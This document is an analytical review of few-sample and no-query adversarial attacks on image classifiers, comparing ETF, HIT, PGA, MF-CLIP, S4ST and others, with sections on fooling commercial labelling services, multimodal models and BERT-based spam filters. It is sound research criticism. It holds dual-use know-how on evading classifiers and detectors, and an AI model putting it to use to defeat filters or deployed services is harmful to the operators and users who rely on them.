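HIT weakens the evidence for the early-layer argument. Sun and colleagues infer from their attack's success that early layers trained on 1,000 pictures come close to the target's. At a budget of 25.5/255, ETF eliminated about 74% of seven targets' correct answers. HIT, which uses no surrogate, eliminated about 98% on the same seven architectures at that budget, and 87% at 16/255. A high success rate at 25.5/255 therefore does not show that the attacker's surrogate resembles the target.

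The small surrogate may just be an indirect way to produce a disruptive pattern. Training on almost any photographs produces edge detectors, and attacking edge detectors produces edge-like noise. That noise would disrupt most networks, whether or not their filters matched the surrogate's. The auto-encoder attack may work similarly. Its images sometimes show moiré-like bands, and Li and colleagues say the images look very different from those made with a surrogate trained on the full data.

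Sun and colleagues could reply that a better-trained surrogate makes the attack stronger even when the budget stays the same. Their attack was much weaker without augmentation, and Li and colleagues' results with 20 images depended heavily on how they trained the surrogate.

But the quality of a drawn pattern matters just as much. Replacing random noise with a checkerboard lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 25.3%, with no surrogate involved. Better training might therefore help by giving the surrogate cleaner edge detectors, which produce more regular noise, without bringing it closer to a particular target. The reply shows that good early layers help the attacker, but not that they do so by making the surrogate approximate the target.

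A direct comparison would help separate the two explanations. Sun and colleagues report no baseline with random or patterned noise, and Zhang and colleagues cite the ETF paper but do not compare HIT with ETF. The comparison would measure accuracy under random noise, HIT's circles and ETF, using the same pictures, the same seven targets and the same budget. If ETF did clearly better than the best drawn pattern, the surrogate would be adding something beyond general knowledge of image networks. If the circles did as well or better, as the separate results suggest they would at 25.5/255, ETF's success would not be evidence of approximation.

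The researchers could also swap ETF's perturbations between pictures, giving each picture the changes computed for another. A perturbation that worked almost as well on the wrong picture would be acting as a general-purpose pattern. One that worked only on its own picture would depend on how the surrogate responds to that picture, and it could fool the target only if the target responded similarly.

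## How the results change with smaller perturbations, fewer images and other targets

In its main test, ETF came within about three percentage points of a full-data surrogate. That test used ordinary ImageNet models, a perturbation budget of 0.1 (25.5/255) and a surrogate trained on 1,000 images. Sun and colleagues also changed one condition at a time, and in several of these tests the gap is much wider. The table gives average accuracy under attack in per cent, with plain PGD used throughout.

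| Setting | Clean images | Small surrogate, output | Small surrogate, early layers | Small surrogate, ETF | Full-data surrogate, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, budget 0.1 | 66.99 | 50.31 | 26.69 | 17.37 | 14.25 |
| ImageNet, budget 0.05 | 66.99 | 58.80 | 47.58 | 42.61 | 23.69 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 limit | 66.99 | 40.38 | 30.55 | 25.58 | 10.78 |
| CIFAR-10, budget 0.1 | 93.74 | 53.64 | 27.30 | 22.38 | 3.11 |

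### Half the budget

Halving the perturbation budget from 0.1 to 0.05 widened the gap between ETF and the full-data surrogate from 3 points to 19. The share of correct answers that ETF turned wrong fell from 74% to 36%, while the full-data surrogate's share fell from 79% to 65%. At 0.1, ETF did more damage than the full-data surrogate on Inception v3. At 0.05, it did less on all seven targets, by 6.5 points on SENet and 26 on DenseNet. Sun and colleagues present this test as evidence that ETF stays powerful under a stricter limit, but do not comment on the gap.

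A large perturbation limit can hide a difference in quality between two surrogates. Suppose a target adds or subtracts 100 pixel values, and the total for a picture is 4 above zero. The first surrogate has the right sign for 95 pixels and the wrong sign for 5, so using it to change every pixel by ε lowers the total by 90ε. The second has 75 right and 25 wrong, so using it lowers the total by 50ε. With ε at 0.1, the total falls by 9 or 5, and both attacks push it below zero. With ε at 0.05, it falls by 4.5 or 2.5, and only the attack using the first surrogate succeeds.

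The second attacker needs 1.8 times the first one's budget for the same effect. The real results suggest a similar ratio. The full-data surrogate reduces accuracy to 23.69% at a budget of 0.05. By linear interpolation between its two results, ETF would need a budget of about 0.0875 to do the same, or 1.75 times as much. Sun and colleagues report no results at 16/255, the usual budget in transfer research, but the same rough method gives an accuracy of about 36% for ETF and about 21% for the full-data surrogate.

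The auto-encoder attacks from the 2020 no-box paper are similarly sensitive to the perturbation budget. When Li and colleagues cut it from 0.1 to 0.08, the targets' accuracy rose by 7 to 12 points under these attacks, but by only 3 points under the full-data attack.

The worst-case search in ETF also contributed less at the smaller budget. It lowered accuracy by 5.0 points more than the plain early-layer attack did, compared with 9.3 points more at a budget of 0.1.

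Sun and colleagues also tried limiting the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This lets an attacker change some pixel values a lot if it changes others only a little. They set the limit to the norm that results from changing every value by 16 steps out of 255. With plain PGD, ETF left accuracy 15 points higher than the full-data attack did. Input diversity hardly helped ETF, which then left 24.99% accuracy, but it cut accuracy under the full-data attack to 2.78%, so the gap grew to 22 points.

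### Smaller pictures, fewer classes

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. At a budget of 0.1 the gap is again 19 points, but here it comes from a stronger full-data surrogate rather than a weaker ETF. The full-data surrogate turned 97% of correct answers wrong, compared with 79% on ImageNet. ETF turned 76% wrong, about the same share as on ImageNet.

Sun and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 results as consistent with those on ImageNet. The methods rank in the same order, but the CIFAR-10 results don't show the narrow gap that the team stresses in its abstract and conclusion. The paper also does not say how many CIFAR-10 images the small surrogate trained on. One per class would be ten images, and a thousand images would be a hundred per class, so this test is hard to compare with the ImageNet one as a measure of what an attacker can do with little data.

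### From two images to ten thousand

The abstract of the ETF paper describes a scenario with "only several test samples", but the paper's main result needs 1,000. If the team drew those images entirely at random from the validation set, which has 50 per class, then one image per class is only an average, and about 36% of the classes would have no image.

The team did test smaller numbers, with ETF at a budget of 0.1:

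| Training images | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers destroyed | Points behind full-data surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.36% | 41% | 25.1 |
| 10 | 29.89% | 55% | 15.6 |
| 50 | 25.36% | 62% | 11.1 |
| 100 | 23.23% | 65% | 9.0 |
| 500 | 19.66% | 71% | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 17.37% | 74% | 3.1 |
| 5,000 | 15.83% | 76% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 14.24% | 79% | 0.0 |

An attacker with "several" samples in the everyday sense therefore lowers accuracy by 15 to 25 points less than one with 10,000. Even so, the attack works surprisingly well with very few images. Ten images cause 70% of the drop in accuracy that 10,000 cause, and 1,000 come within 3 points of the full drop.

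This pattern fits the early-layer argument, since Asano and colleagues trained a useful first layer on one photograph. It fits the rival explanation equally well, because more images would improve a surrogate's attacks very little if almost any edge-like noise does heavy damage at this budget, as HIT's drawn circles suggest. The paper does not include a curve measured at 0.05, which would be more informative because the quality of the surrogate matters more there.

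Sun and colleagues conclude from the last row that 10,000 images can work as well as 1.2 million. That holds only against the full-data attack with plain PGD, since the full-data attack with input diversity does better than every result in the table.

The effect of the number of images is also hard to separate from the effect of training length. Li and colleagues found that their prototype auto-encoders attacked better with more images, while the rotation and jigsaw versions seemed to do better with fewer. They attributed the second result to capping training at 15,000 steps, because the rotation and jigsaw networks came closer to finishing their task within that limit when they had fewer images.

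### Pictures from somewhere else

Some attackers cannot get even a few images like those the target handles. Sun and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows roughly where a self-driving car operates but has none of its camera images. To imitate this, they used a ResNet-50 trained on a different dataset, STL-10, as the surrogate, without training it further. They mention using two ImageNet images, presumably the one under attack and its guide. The targets' average accuracy fell to 15.96%, lower than with the surrogate trained on 1,000 ImageNet images.

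Sun and colleagues call this a surprising success, but their surrogate was trained on far more than a handful of images. STL-10 has 5,000 labelled training images, 500 in each of ten classes, and another 100,000 without labels, according to git-disl's page on the dataset. They do not specify which part their ResNet-50 was trained on, but the labelled part alone is five times the number they usually use. The result is almost the same as the 15.83% they got from 5,000 ImageNet images. The ResNet-50 is also a much larger network than their usual surrogate.

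STL-10 is also not clearly "out-of-distribution", the team's term for it, because its pictures come from ImageNet and some may be in the targets' training set. Jalwana and colleagues object to this kind of hidden help. The test shows that an attacker can use a surrogate trained on fewer classes and smaller pictures, but it gives little evidence about data from an unrelated source.

### Targets trained to resist attack

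In adversarial training, the developer creates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Sun and colleagues attacked three versions of a ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The attacks used a budget of 25.5/255. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Budget in training | Clean images | ETF | 2020 auto-encoders | Full-data surrogate | Full access to target |
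|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.43 | 16.97 | 24.53 | 8.20 | 0.00 |
| 4/255 | 55.62 | 29.13 | 39.62 | 48.11 | 0.00 |
| 8/255 | 41.68 | 26.14 | 35.87 | 38.24 | 0.48 |

Of the three transfer attacks, the full-data surrogate did the most damage on the ordinary network but the least on both defended networks. Against the 4/255 version of the defended network, ETF turned 48% of correct answers wrong, while the full-data attack turned only 13% wrong. Sun and colleagues call the reversal interesting and leave it for future work.

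The most likely explanation is that the networks use different features. Ordinary training teaches a network to use any pattern that helps predict the label, including faint patterns that a change of a few steps per pixel can reverse. Adversarial training discourages reliance on these faint patterns, because its training examples keep reversing them. A full-data surrogate with ordinary training relies on them, so its gradient largely points towards changes that a defended target has learned to ignore. Attacks on early layers and on auto-encoders may instead distort coarser features, such as edges and local shapes, which the defended target still relies on.

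The size of the perturbation also matters. The limit was more than three times the one used to train one defended network and more than six times the one used to train the other. Adversarial training offers no assurance against perturbations that much larger, and an attacker with full access reduced both networks' accuracy to almost zero. The results could be quite different at 4/255 or 8/255, but the paper reports no tests at those sizes.

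The auto-encoders also did better than the full-data surrogate on both defended networks, so the reversal does not depend on anything specific to ETF. It may not depend on the shortage of data either. The full-data attack targeted the surrogate's output, and the team did not try ETF or a plain early-layer attack on that surrogate. If such an attack had also succeeded against the defended networks, the part of the surrogate attacked would explain the reversal, rather than the number of training images.

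The same reversal occurred on CIFAR-10. The team attacked four of the most robust models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. On average, these models correctly labelled 88.75% of clean pictures, 83.55% of those altered by the full-data attack and 71.20% of those altered by ETF. ETF was again the stronger attack, but it made only 20% of the correct labels wrong, compared with 76% on ordinary CIFAR-10 models.

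The defence therefore helped against every attacker without inside access, and it helped most against the one with the most data. Li and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar result. Their examples reduced an adversarially trained ResNet's accuracy to 39.24%, compared with 54.12% for examples from small ordinary classifiers. They describe normal adversarial training as insecure against no-box attacks, but with a perturbation budget that large, it is insecure against most attacks.

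An operator can also try to detect altered pictures instead of classifying them correctly. Sun and colleagues tested two detectors that examine a network's inner features. One had a 98.7% chance of rating a random ETF example as more suspicious than a random clean picture, and the other had a 99.6% chance. ETF was only slightly harder to detect than a full-data PGD attack, for which the chances were 99.6% and almost 100%. The ETF figures conflict with the paper's claim that ETF has a high probability of evading these detectors.

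### Borrowed figures for the older attack

The claim that ETF improves on the 2020 auto-encoders depends mainly on a table of seven ImageNet targets. Sun and colleagues do not appear to have run the auto-encoders for this table. Six of the seven auto-encoder figures match those of Li and colleagues to the second decimal place, and the seventh, for Wide ResNet, is 33.16% instead of the older paper's 33.14%.

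Because the two papers used different test pictures, the table below measures each attack against its own clean accuracy, target by target.

| Target | Clean accuracy, 2020 paper | Clean accuracy, 2022 paper | Destroyed by auto-encoders | Destroyed by ETF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 86.26% | 67.43% | 78% | 79% |
| Inception v3 | 86.64% | 64.36% | 61% | 69% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.72% | 74.21% | 61% | 67% |
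| DenseNet | 85.46% | 73.34% | 70% | 66% |
| SENet | 90.14% | 51.28% | 53% | 86% |
| Wide ResNet | 88.90% | 73.22% | 63% | 72% |
| MobileNet | 83.88% | 65.06% | 81% | 84% |

SENet accounts for much of ETF's advantage. Without it, ETF turned an average of 73% of correct answers into wrong ones, and the auto-encoders 69%. SENet's clean accuracy differs by 39 points between the papers, so the teams may have used different versions of the network or prepared the pictures differently. The MobileNet versions may also differ, since the 2022 paper calls the network version 2 in the text and version 3 in its tables, while the 2020 figures are for version 2.

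The attackers also had different amounts of data. With ten images, ETF turned 55% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with an average of 66% for the auto-encoders, each trained on at most 20 images. But the auto-encoders would need about 5,000 images in total to cover all 500 classes in the 2020 test, two at a time.

The test on defended networks gives a fairer comparison. Li and colleagues report no figure for an ordinary ResNet-50, so Sun and colleagues probably ran the auto-encoders themselves for this test, on the same pictures as ETF. ETF cut the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 16.97%, and the auto-encoders cut it to 24.53%. On each defended version, accuracy was about ten points lower under ETF than under the auto-encoders. This is better evidence that ETF is the stronger attack at 0.1, although it still had more images per surrogate.

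Two smaller slips affect the comparison. Sun and colleagues criticise the older method as slow because it trains 20 auto-encoders for each category, whereas Li and colleagues describe one auto-encoder with 20 decoders for each pair of classes. In the test with 5,000 pictures, every full-data figure is the same as in the test with 1,000, so the 2.1-point gap between ETF and the full-data attack in that table seems to be based on results from two different sets of pictures.

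### Surrogates that learn without labels

Later researchers have mostly tried to train a better surrogate without labels. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) starts from the auto-encoders of the 2020 paper, the most effective of which needed labelled pictures. Instead of using labels, it adds a small disturbance to each picture, chosen to maximise the restoration error, and trains the surrogate to restore the original pixels. This discourages the surrogate from memorising a few samples. The attacker then looks for changes that the surrogate restores badly.

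Wang, Guo and Wang (2024), in *AGS*, use contrastive learning, as Sun and colleagues did for their unlabelled surrogate. They add a slightly adversarial copy of each picture to two ordinary ones and train the surrogate to treat all three alike. They also train it to respond consistently to the adversarial copy when that copy is altered further, by varying amounts. They report that the surrogate works at least as well as models trained on all of ImageNet against targets that include transformers and robustly trained models. They claim that an attacker's data can be unlabelled and come from another domain, but not that a handful of pictures is enough.

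*PGA* (2026) does limit the number of images, normally to 4,000 unlabelled ones. Its attacker trains two networks from scratch. The first is a ResNet-18 surrogate, which learns by matching different views of each image. With so few images, this training tends to collapse, with the network giving nearly the same output for everything. *PGA* therefore makes the task harder in stages. According to a summary on the site Papernotes, the surrogate trains only on ordinary views for the first 200 of 500 passes, and the training then gradually adds adversarial changes of up to 0.01 of the brightness range.

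The second network is a generator, G, which turns any picture into an adversarial example in one step. With φ again standing for the surrogate's layers up to a chosen depth, its basic objective is to minimise

s( φ(G(x)), φ(x) )

where s is the similarity between two sets of features. ETF pulls a picture's features towards those of a guide, whereas this objective pushes them away from where they started. The generator applies the same objective to separate regions of the picture, so that the perturbation covers all of it, and a further term keeps the texture consistent from one region to the next. Once trained, the generator needs no gradient steps for new pictures, which makes the attack much faster than ETF.

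All three methods expose the surrogate to small adversarial changes while it trains, whereas ETF doesn't change the surrogate and applies its worst-case disturbances when making each example. Adversarial training may also help against defended targets, if a surrogate that has learned to ignore faint patterns has a gradient more like those of the targets.

How the surrogate was trained made a large difference in *PGA*. With the same kind of generator, three standard methods of learning without labels gave average success rates of 52% to 54% on convolutional networks. The staged training gave 65%, and the added objectives for the generator raised this to 71%.

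### Newer targets and a deeper layer

None of the seven main targets in the ETF paper was a transformer, a type of network that cuts a picture into patches and computes how they relate to one another. The PGA paper tested nine convolutional networks and five newer networks, all transformers or MLPs (networks that also work on patches but combine them with simpler layers). The perturbation budget was 16/255, and the figures are average success rates.

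| Training data | Convolutional networks | Transformers and MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 ImageNet pictures | 71.39% | 47.50% |
| 2,000 ImageNet pictures | 67.59% | 42.51% |
| 4,000 paintings | 62.42% | 41.71% |
| 4,000 photographs of flowers | 64.38% | 43.72% |

The attack was much less effective on the newer designs, and the averages obscure large differences between models. With 2,000 pictures, it succeeded in 94% of attempts against VGG-16, but in 29% against SE-101, another convolutional network, and 16% against the transformer Swin-B. Results for VGG networks, which are common targets in this literature, are a poor guide to how well the attack would work on an unknown model.

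Halving the number of images weakened the attack by 4 to 5 points. The researchers doubled the number of passes to keep total training the same, so this test isolates the effect of the image count better than Li and colleagues' did. It did not go as low as the tens of images that defined the original no-box problem.

The paintings and flowers are a better test of unrelated data than STL-10, because paintings differ in style from ImageNet's photographs and the flower collection covers a very narrow range of subjects. The attacker did between 4 and 9 points worse with either set. An attacker with a few thousand pictures of almost anything seems to do not much worse than one with the right pictures, which agrees with the strong results that Jalwana and colleagues got from scraped pictures.

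Where Sun and colleagues found the surrogate's first block sufficient, the PGA researchers got their best results from the second:

| Part of the surrogate attacked | Convolutional networks | Transformers and MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling layer before the first block | 39.00% | 21.61% |
| First block | 58.51% | 33.31% |
| Second block | 71.39% | 47.50% |
| Third block | 66.17% | 43.12% |
| Fourth block | 65.35% | 42.40% |

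The first of the ResNet's four stages, or "blocks", was the worst, 13 points behind the second on convolutional networks. The two experiments differ in perturbation limit, attack and number of images, so they do not directly contradict each other. Both fit the idea that the best layer is the last one the surrogate and target share, which should lie deeper in a better-trained surrogate. Early layers may be enough for a strong attack at 0.1 but still be a poor choice for an attacker with a better surrogate and a smaller perturbation limit.

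ETF's performance under these conditions is less certain, because the PGA supplement compares PGA only with other generators. The Papernotes summary lists success rates of 39.59% for ETF and 50.26% for AGS on the convolutional networks, and 23.17% and 31.39% on the newer ones. Its PGA figures agree with the supplement's, but its ETF and AGS figures are second-hand and therefore provisional. The 39.59% figure is at least plausible, because the straight-line estimate for 16/255 implies that ETF would turn about 46% of correct answers into errors on Sun and colleagues' seven convolutional targets.

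The supplement also has no comparison with a drawn pattern such as HIT's circles, which scored 88.67% at the same budget on different convolutional networks and pictures. That figure does not prove HIT is stronger than PGA, but until someone runs both on the same targets, it is unclear whether an attacker gains anything by training a surrogate on a few thousand pictures.

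## Whether real attackers face these limits

The few-sample experiments test whether an attack can work with a few images, no queries and no training data. An operator also needs to know whether potential attackers face these limits.

An operator can enforce some of the limits by keeping the model's parameters and training pictures private and restricting who may submit images, but nobody can stop an attacker from starting with a well-trained network. Li and colleagues excluded such networks from their setting, and Sun and colleagues trained their usual surrogate from random parameters. But anyone can freely download a network trained on a million or more photographs. The shortage of data is therefore mostly an experimental condition when the target is an ordinary photograph classifier.

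### Free models as surrogates

*MF-CLIP* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) kept the ban on queries and on the target's training data but let the attacker use CLIP, a public network trained on 400 million captioned pictures, as a surrogate. Adversarial examples made with the unmodified CLIP transferred less well than those made with ImageNet networks of the same ResNet-50 design. The paper attributes this to CLIP separating broad categories but leaving little room between similar ones. In a collection of 37 pet breeds, CLIP kept the cats well apart from the dogs but crowded the individual breeds together.

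They therefore fine-tuned CLIP on labelled pictures of the target's classes, using a loss designed to separate the classes by a margin. The loss uses the angle between a picture's features and the direction that represents each class, and adds a fixed margin to the angle for the correct class before comparing it with the others. Suppose a picture's features lie 40 degrees from the correct class and 45 degrees from the nearest other class. The picture is already classified correctly, but with a margin of 10 degrees the correct class counts as 50 degrees away, so training keeps moving the features closer to it. The team then trained a generator to produce pictures that fool the fine-tuned network.

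They tested untargeted attacks at a budget of 16/255 on seven image collections, from flowers and cars to satellite images. Accuracy fell by an average of 54 to 59 percentage points, depending on the model attacked, compared with 38 to 42 for AGS, the best earlier method. The attacker fine-tuned on each collection's whole test set in these tests. They also tried using 199 flower pictures from 102 classes, fewer than two per class on average. The table shows the drop in accuracy on the flower collection, in percentage points.

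| Target | Best earlier attack | MF-CLIP, 199 pictures | MF-CLIP, whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 17.34 | 21.23 | 46.89 |
| RegNetX-1.6GF | 25.46 | 29.76 | 61.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 14.54 | 27.37 | 56.07 |

With 199 pictures, the attack did a little under half as much damage, but it still beat every earlier method. This is close to the amount of data Sun and colleagues gave their attacker per class, and the attacker gets the rest from the free network.

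Much of the advantage that Zhang, Qiu and colleagues report on flowers probably comes from their generator, although they credit the fine-tuned surrogate for their results. When they gave a fine-tuned CLIP to an earlier attack called SIA, the attack's effect on EfficientNet-B0 hardly changed for flowers (10.39 points before, 10.08 after), though it nearly doubled for pictures of food. They guarantee that the fine-tuning pictures do not overlap with the targets' training sets, but give no such guarantee for the 400 million pictures CLIP was originally trained on.

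### A chosen wrong label

In *S4ST*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) tackle the harder task of making the target return one particular wrong label. They call their method "data-free" because it needs no images other than the one under attack, but its surrogate is a ready-made ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet.

Ordinary gradient steps with momentum produced the chosen label on only 0.8% of attempts, because the picture quickly overfits the surrogate. S4ST randomly resizes the picture before each step, both as a whole and in separate blocks, so the perturbation has to work at many scales. It also mixes in flips and colour changes. To choose these operations without access to any target, the team put simple transformations in front of the surrogate and treated each combination as a stand-in for an unknown model.

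At a perturbation limit of 16/255, S4ST produced the chosen label in 83.0% of attempts across 14 ImageNet models, compared with 68.8% for the best earlier method of this kind. Its average success rate was 92.3% on convolutional networks and 73.8% on transformers. The researchers attribute this success to the fact that nearly all developers train models on random crops of varying size. A ResNet-50 trained without such crops was harder to attack, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to 69.0%.

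All 14 targets had learned ImageNet's classes, an overlap Jalwana and colleagues would object to. The tests on three commercial image-labelling services largely avoid this problem because the attacker had no control over how the companies trained their models. The team sent each service 100 pictures for each of five chosen labels.

| Service | One surrogate | Several surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 55.0% | 86.0% |
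| Azure | 66.8% | 93.0% |
| Baidu | 87.0% | 96.0% |

An attempt counted as successful if the chosen label, or a listed equivalent, appeared anywhere among the labels the service returned, even alongside the correct one. Some equivalents were loose. On Google's service, "snout" counted as "hippopotamus", but an unaltered picture of a dog might well be labelled "snout" too. The team checked unaltered pictures only on Baidu, where none counted as successes, so Google's figures may be somewhat high. Even so, these results are much stronger evidence about commercial services than the earlier test on Clarifai, which measured only whether the service got a face wrong, or the handful of examples from Google that HIT's developers showed.

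The same pictures also misled four models that handle images and text. When asked to pick the best description from six options, the models chose the attacker's label 58.2% of the time with one surrogate and 83.8% with several. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

### A few queries in place of none

Some attackers can send a limited number of queries, and public data makes each query more useful. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, begin with the form of the gradient:

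∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀv

The matrix J(x) has one row per class, showing how strongly each pixel value affects that class's score, and v has one number per class. The gradient is therefore a sum of the rows, weighted by the numbers in v. For a classifier of 200 bird species that takes 150,000 pixel values, the gradient lies in a space of at most 200 dimensions. An attacker who knew that space would have far fewer directions to try.

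J(x) changes from picture to picture, and the attacker doesn't know it for the target. The derivation gives no single small space that works for every picture and every model, so the team had to learn an approximate one. They computed gradients on a public DenseNet-121 for a set of auxiliary pictures, trained an auto-encoder to compress those gradients, and drew the directions for their queries from its decoder.

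A standard attack took about 10,000 queries to reduce the accuracy of a bird classifier that returned only labels to 66%. With the auto-encoder and 9,000 auxiliary pictures, it took fewer than 1,000 queries. In another test, on a bird classifier trained from scratch, the median perturbation needed to change the label, measured by its ℓ2 norm, was 1.81 for the standard attack, 0.58 with 9,000 auxiliary pictures and 0.72 with 1,000. When the auxiliary pictures were photographs of celebrities' faces, the median was still only about 0.76. The gain was much smaller on a car classifier, where the median fell from 3.84 to about 3.4.

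This attack needs queries, so it is not a no-box attack. But it makes the ban on queries more important than the shortage of pictures. A limit of several thousand queries per customer would have stopped the standard attack on the bird classifier well before that point, but not the improved one.

### Models with no close public relative

These limits are more plausible for specialised systems. A factory may train an inspection model on its own scans, and an army may train a classifier on radar images that it never publishes. No public network may exist for the same task. The model may also run inside a closed system that accepts no outside queries, or one that logs them all. An attacker might then have only a few sample images.

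S4ST's results give this argument some support. The method needs a surrogate from the same domain as the target, and the settings that suit ordinary photographs did not suit face verification. For face verification, the team's predictions of success, made without using a target, correlated only weakly with actual success (0.37). The correlation rose to 0.97 after they reduced the attack to scaling alone and changed how they made the predictions. The original settings did work on chest X-rays, where the attack lowered the performance of four classifiers, but the team used a surrogate trained to classify chest X-rays.

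In some specialised fields, however, attackers can find models similar to their target. *Medusa* (2025) tests attacks on systems that look up medical documents to match an image. Its four surrogates shared no training data with the three retrieval models under attack, but three of the surrogates were also medical models.

Many specialised models also start from a public model. Liu, Shi and colleagues note that computer vision developers commonly train a network on ImageNet, then adapt it to the new task. Even if the final training pictures are secret, the network's early layers may still resemble those of a network that anyone can download. Sun and colleagues' argument about early layers would then apply much more strongly than it does to a surrogate trained on 1,000 images.

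The MF-CLIP tests show how hard it is to judge a classifier's safety from the subject of its images. BIA, an earlier attack in that comparison that uses a ready-made generator trained on ImageNet, lowered accuracy by 65 to 83 percentage points on satellite images but by only 6 to 25 on flowers, even though satellite images look much less like ImageNet's photographs. Perhaps land-use classifiers depend more on the fine texture that such perturbations disrupt, but the experiment did not test this.

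*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) tested seven networks on four medical image collections and reports average transfer success of 84.5% to 100% among transformers. It used networks trained on ImageNet without fine-tuning them on the medical images. Such networks give no usable diagnosis even before an attack, so a hospital can learn almost nothing from these results about the risk to a working classifier.

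An attacker who cannot query the target is not necessarily short of data. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), the attacker cannot query the target and knows nothing about its design, but has a labelled public dataset to train a surrogate on. An attacker faces all of the no-box limits only if the target is closed, its images are unusual and nobody has released a related model. Such cases surely exist, but they are a small share of the cases in which an attacker has no access to the target.

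### What a dangerous attack requires

Whether an attack is dangerous also depends on what the attacker needs it to do. The few-sample studies tested only the easier versions of several of these needs.

In both main no-box papers, any wrong label counted as a success. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so some of those errors may only confuse one breed with another. Any error may be enough to get a picture past a filter, but someone who wants a stop sign to pass as a speed-limit sign needs that specific label. Sun and colleagues pull each picture towards a guide picture from another class but do not report how often the target model returned the guide's label.

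An attacker who only needs to cause an error can succeed far more often than one who needs a particular label. Liu, Peng and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network with a budget of only 1/255. Their examples produced the chosen label on 2.2% of attempts but caused an error on 31.0% of the pictures the network had originally classified correctly.

**Visibility** matters if a person will see the picture. The main few-sample results use a noise budget of 25.5/255, and viewers often notice much weaker noise. An obvious pattern may not hinder the attacker if only software handles the upload, but it probably would if a clerk compares the photograph with its owner.

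The few-sample studies also worked with image files, in which the attacker can change every pixel exactly. An attacker facing a camera can change only some objects in the scene, and those changes must still work after printing and as distance, angle and light vary. Sun and colleagues' experiments so far do not show that anyone could fool a self-driving car on the road. S4ST's examples still worked after heavy JPEG compression, which is a useful test for uploads but much milder than photographing a print.

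The number of attempts matters as well. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks carry no guarantee of success on a given input, however good their average. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

ETF turned about 74% of correct answers wrong at its largest budget. If attempts were independent, an attacker with two different pictures would have a 93% chance that at least one worked. The real chance is probably lower, because whatever makes one picture fail against a target may make the next one fail too. An attacker who cannot see the outputs also won't know which picture worked. That is a serious obstacle for someone who has to pass a single check, but not for someone uploading thousands of pictures.

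### The no-query setting for text

Many attackers of text filters can try repeatedly. In *Q-FAKER*, Na, Choi and Lee (2025) tested an attack that makes no queries to the filter and gets one attempt per text. The attacker knows the filter's task, such as detecting spam, but not its training data. The surrogate is the public language model GPT-2 with one small added layer, which the attacker trains on a different dataset for the same task.

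Words can't be adjusted slightly the way pixel values can, so the method keeps the first half of the original text and has GPT-2 write a new second half. At each word, gradients from the surrogate shift GPT-2's internal state away from the correct label. The targets were versions of BERT, an older language model, each fine-tuned on one dataset.

| Filter's task | Dataset | Accuracy on original texts | Attack success |
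|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Enron | 99.6% | 0.7% |
| Spam | Assassin | 98.4% | 5.1% |
| Sensitive information | FAS | 97.4% | 43.3% |
| Sensitive information | EDENCE | 95.9% | 54.6% |

Replacing half of a text could also remove whatever made it spam or sensitive, and the filter would then be right to change its answer. The team asked four people to judge a sample. On FAS, they assigned the expected label to 82% of the altered texts and 84% of the originals, so most of the successful attacks there probably caused real errors. They rated the altered texts 3.84 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, which is a much looser standard than a limit on how much each pixel can change.

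The results vary too much between tasks for an average to mean much. Even the lowest success rate, 0.7%, could matter to a spammer. If attempts were independent, sending 100 different messages would give about a 50% chance that at least one got through. Na and colleagues trained their surrogates on about 200,000 texts, so their attacker has plenty of data even though it lacks queries.

### Defences against an attacker who cannot test them

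Adversarial training provides the strongest evidence in defenders' favour. *RobustBlack* compares ordinary and defended ImageNet models at a budget of 4/255, less than a sixth of the main no-box budget. LGV, one of the best transfer attacks in the comparison, changed 87.39% of an ordinary model's answers but only 2.17% of those from a model with a defence from 2020. Square, which uses queries and no surrogate, was the most effective attack on defended models, but its success rate still fell from 79.04% on the ordinary model to 16.06% on the defended one. With a larger budget, apparently 16/255, LGV succeeded on 99.66% of pictures against the ordinary model and 15.16% against the defended one.

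None of those attacks targeted the early layers of a small surrogate. ETF did considerably better against defended networks, but with a larger perturbation limit of 25.5/255. With a limit of 16/255, MF-CLIP lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained models by an average of 12 to 15 percentage points, about a quarter of its effect on ordinary models.

Researchers also publish defended networks, which attackers can use for free as surrogates. Doing so raised success against defended targets by about six and a half percentage points on average. The success rate of an attack called GHOST rose from 0.53% to 8.16% against a highly robust transformer. Against an ordinary target, the same change of surrogate lowered success by about 35 points. The better choice of surrogate therefore depends on whether the operator has used adversarial training, which the attacker has to guess.

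Operators can also choose a defense that is weak against transfer attacks. One defended system in the comparison, which combined a robust network with an ordinary one, ranked second on a public leaderboard that measures resistance to attackers with full access. Yet several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled older models with plain adversarial training, probably because its ordinary network resembled the attackers' surrogates. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean pictures, which may discourage operators from using it if they consider an attack unlikely.

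Detection avoids that loss of accuracy. The two detectors that Sun and colleagues tried caught 96.67% and 97.78% of the ETF examples at the usual threshold for such tests, which lets 95% of clean pictures through.

That threshold also flags one clean picture in twenty. If one upload in 10,000 were an attack, there would be about 500 false alarms for each attack. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks, and the right balance depends on what the operator does with a flagged picture. Asking for a second photograph is a minor inconvenience, but refusing someone entry to a building because of a false alarm is much more serious.

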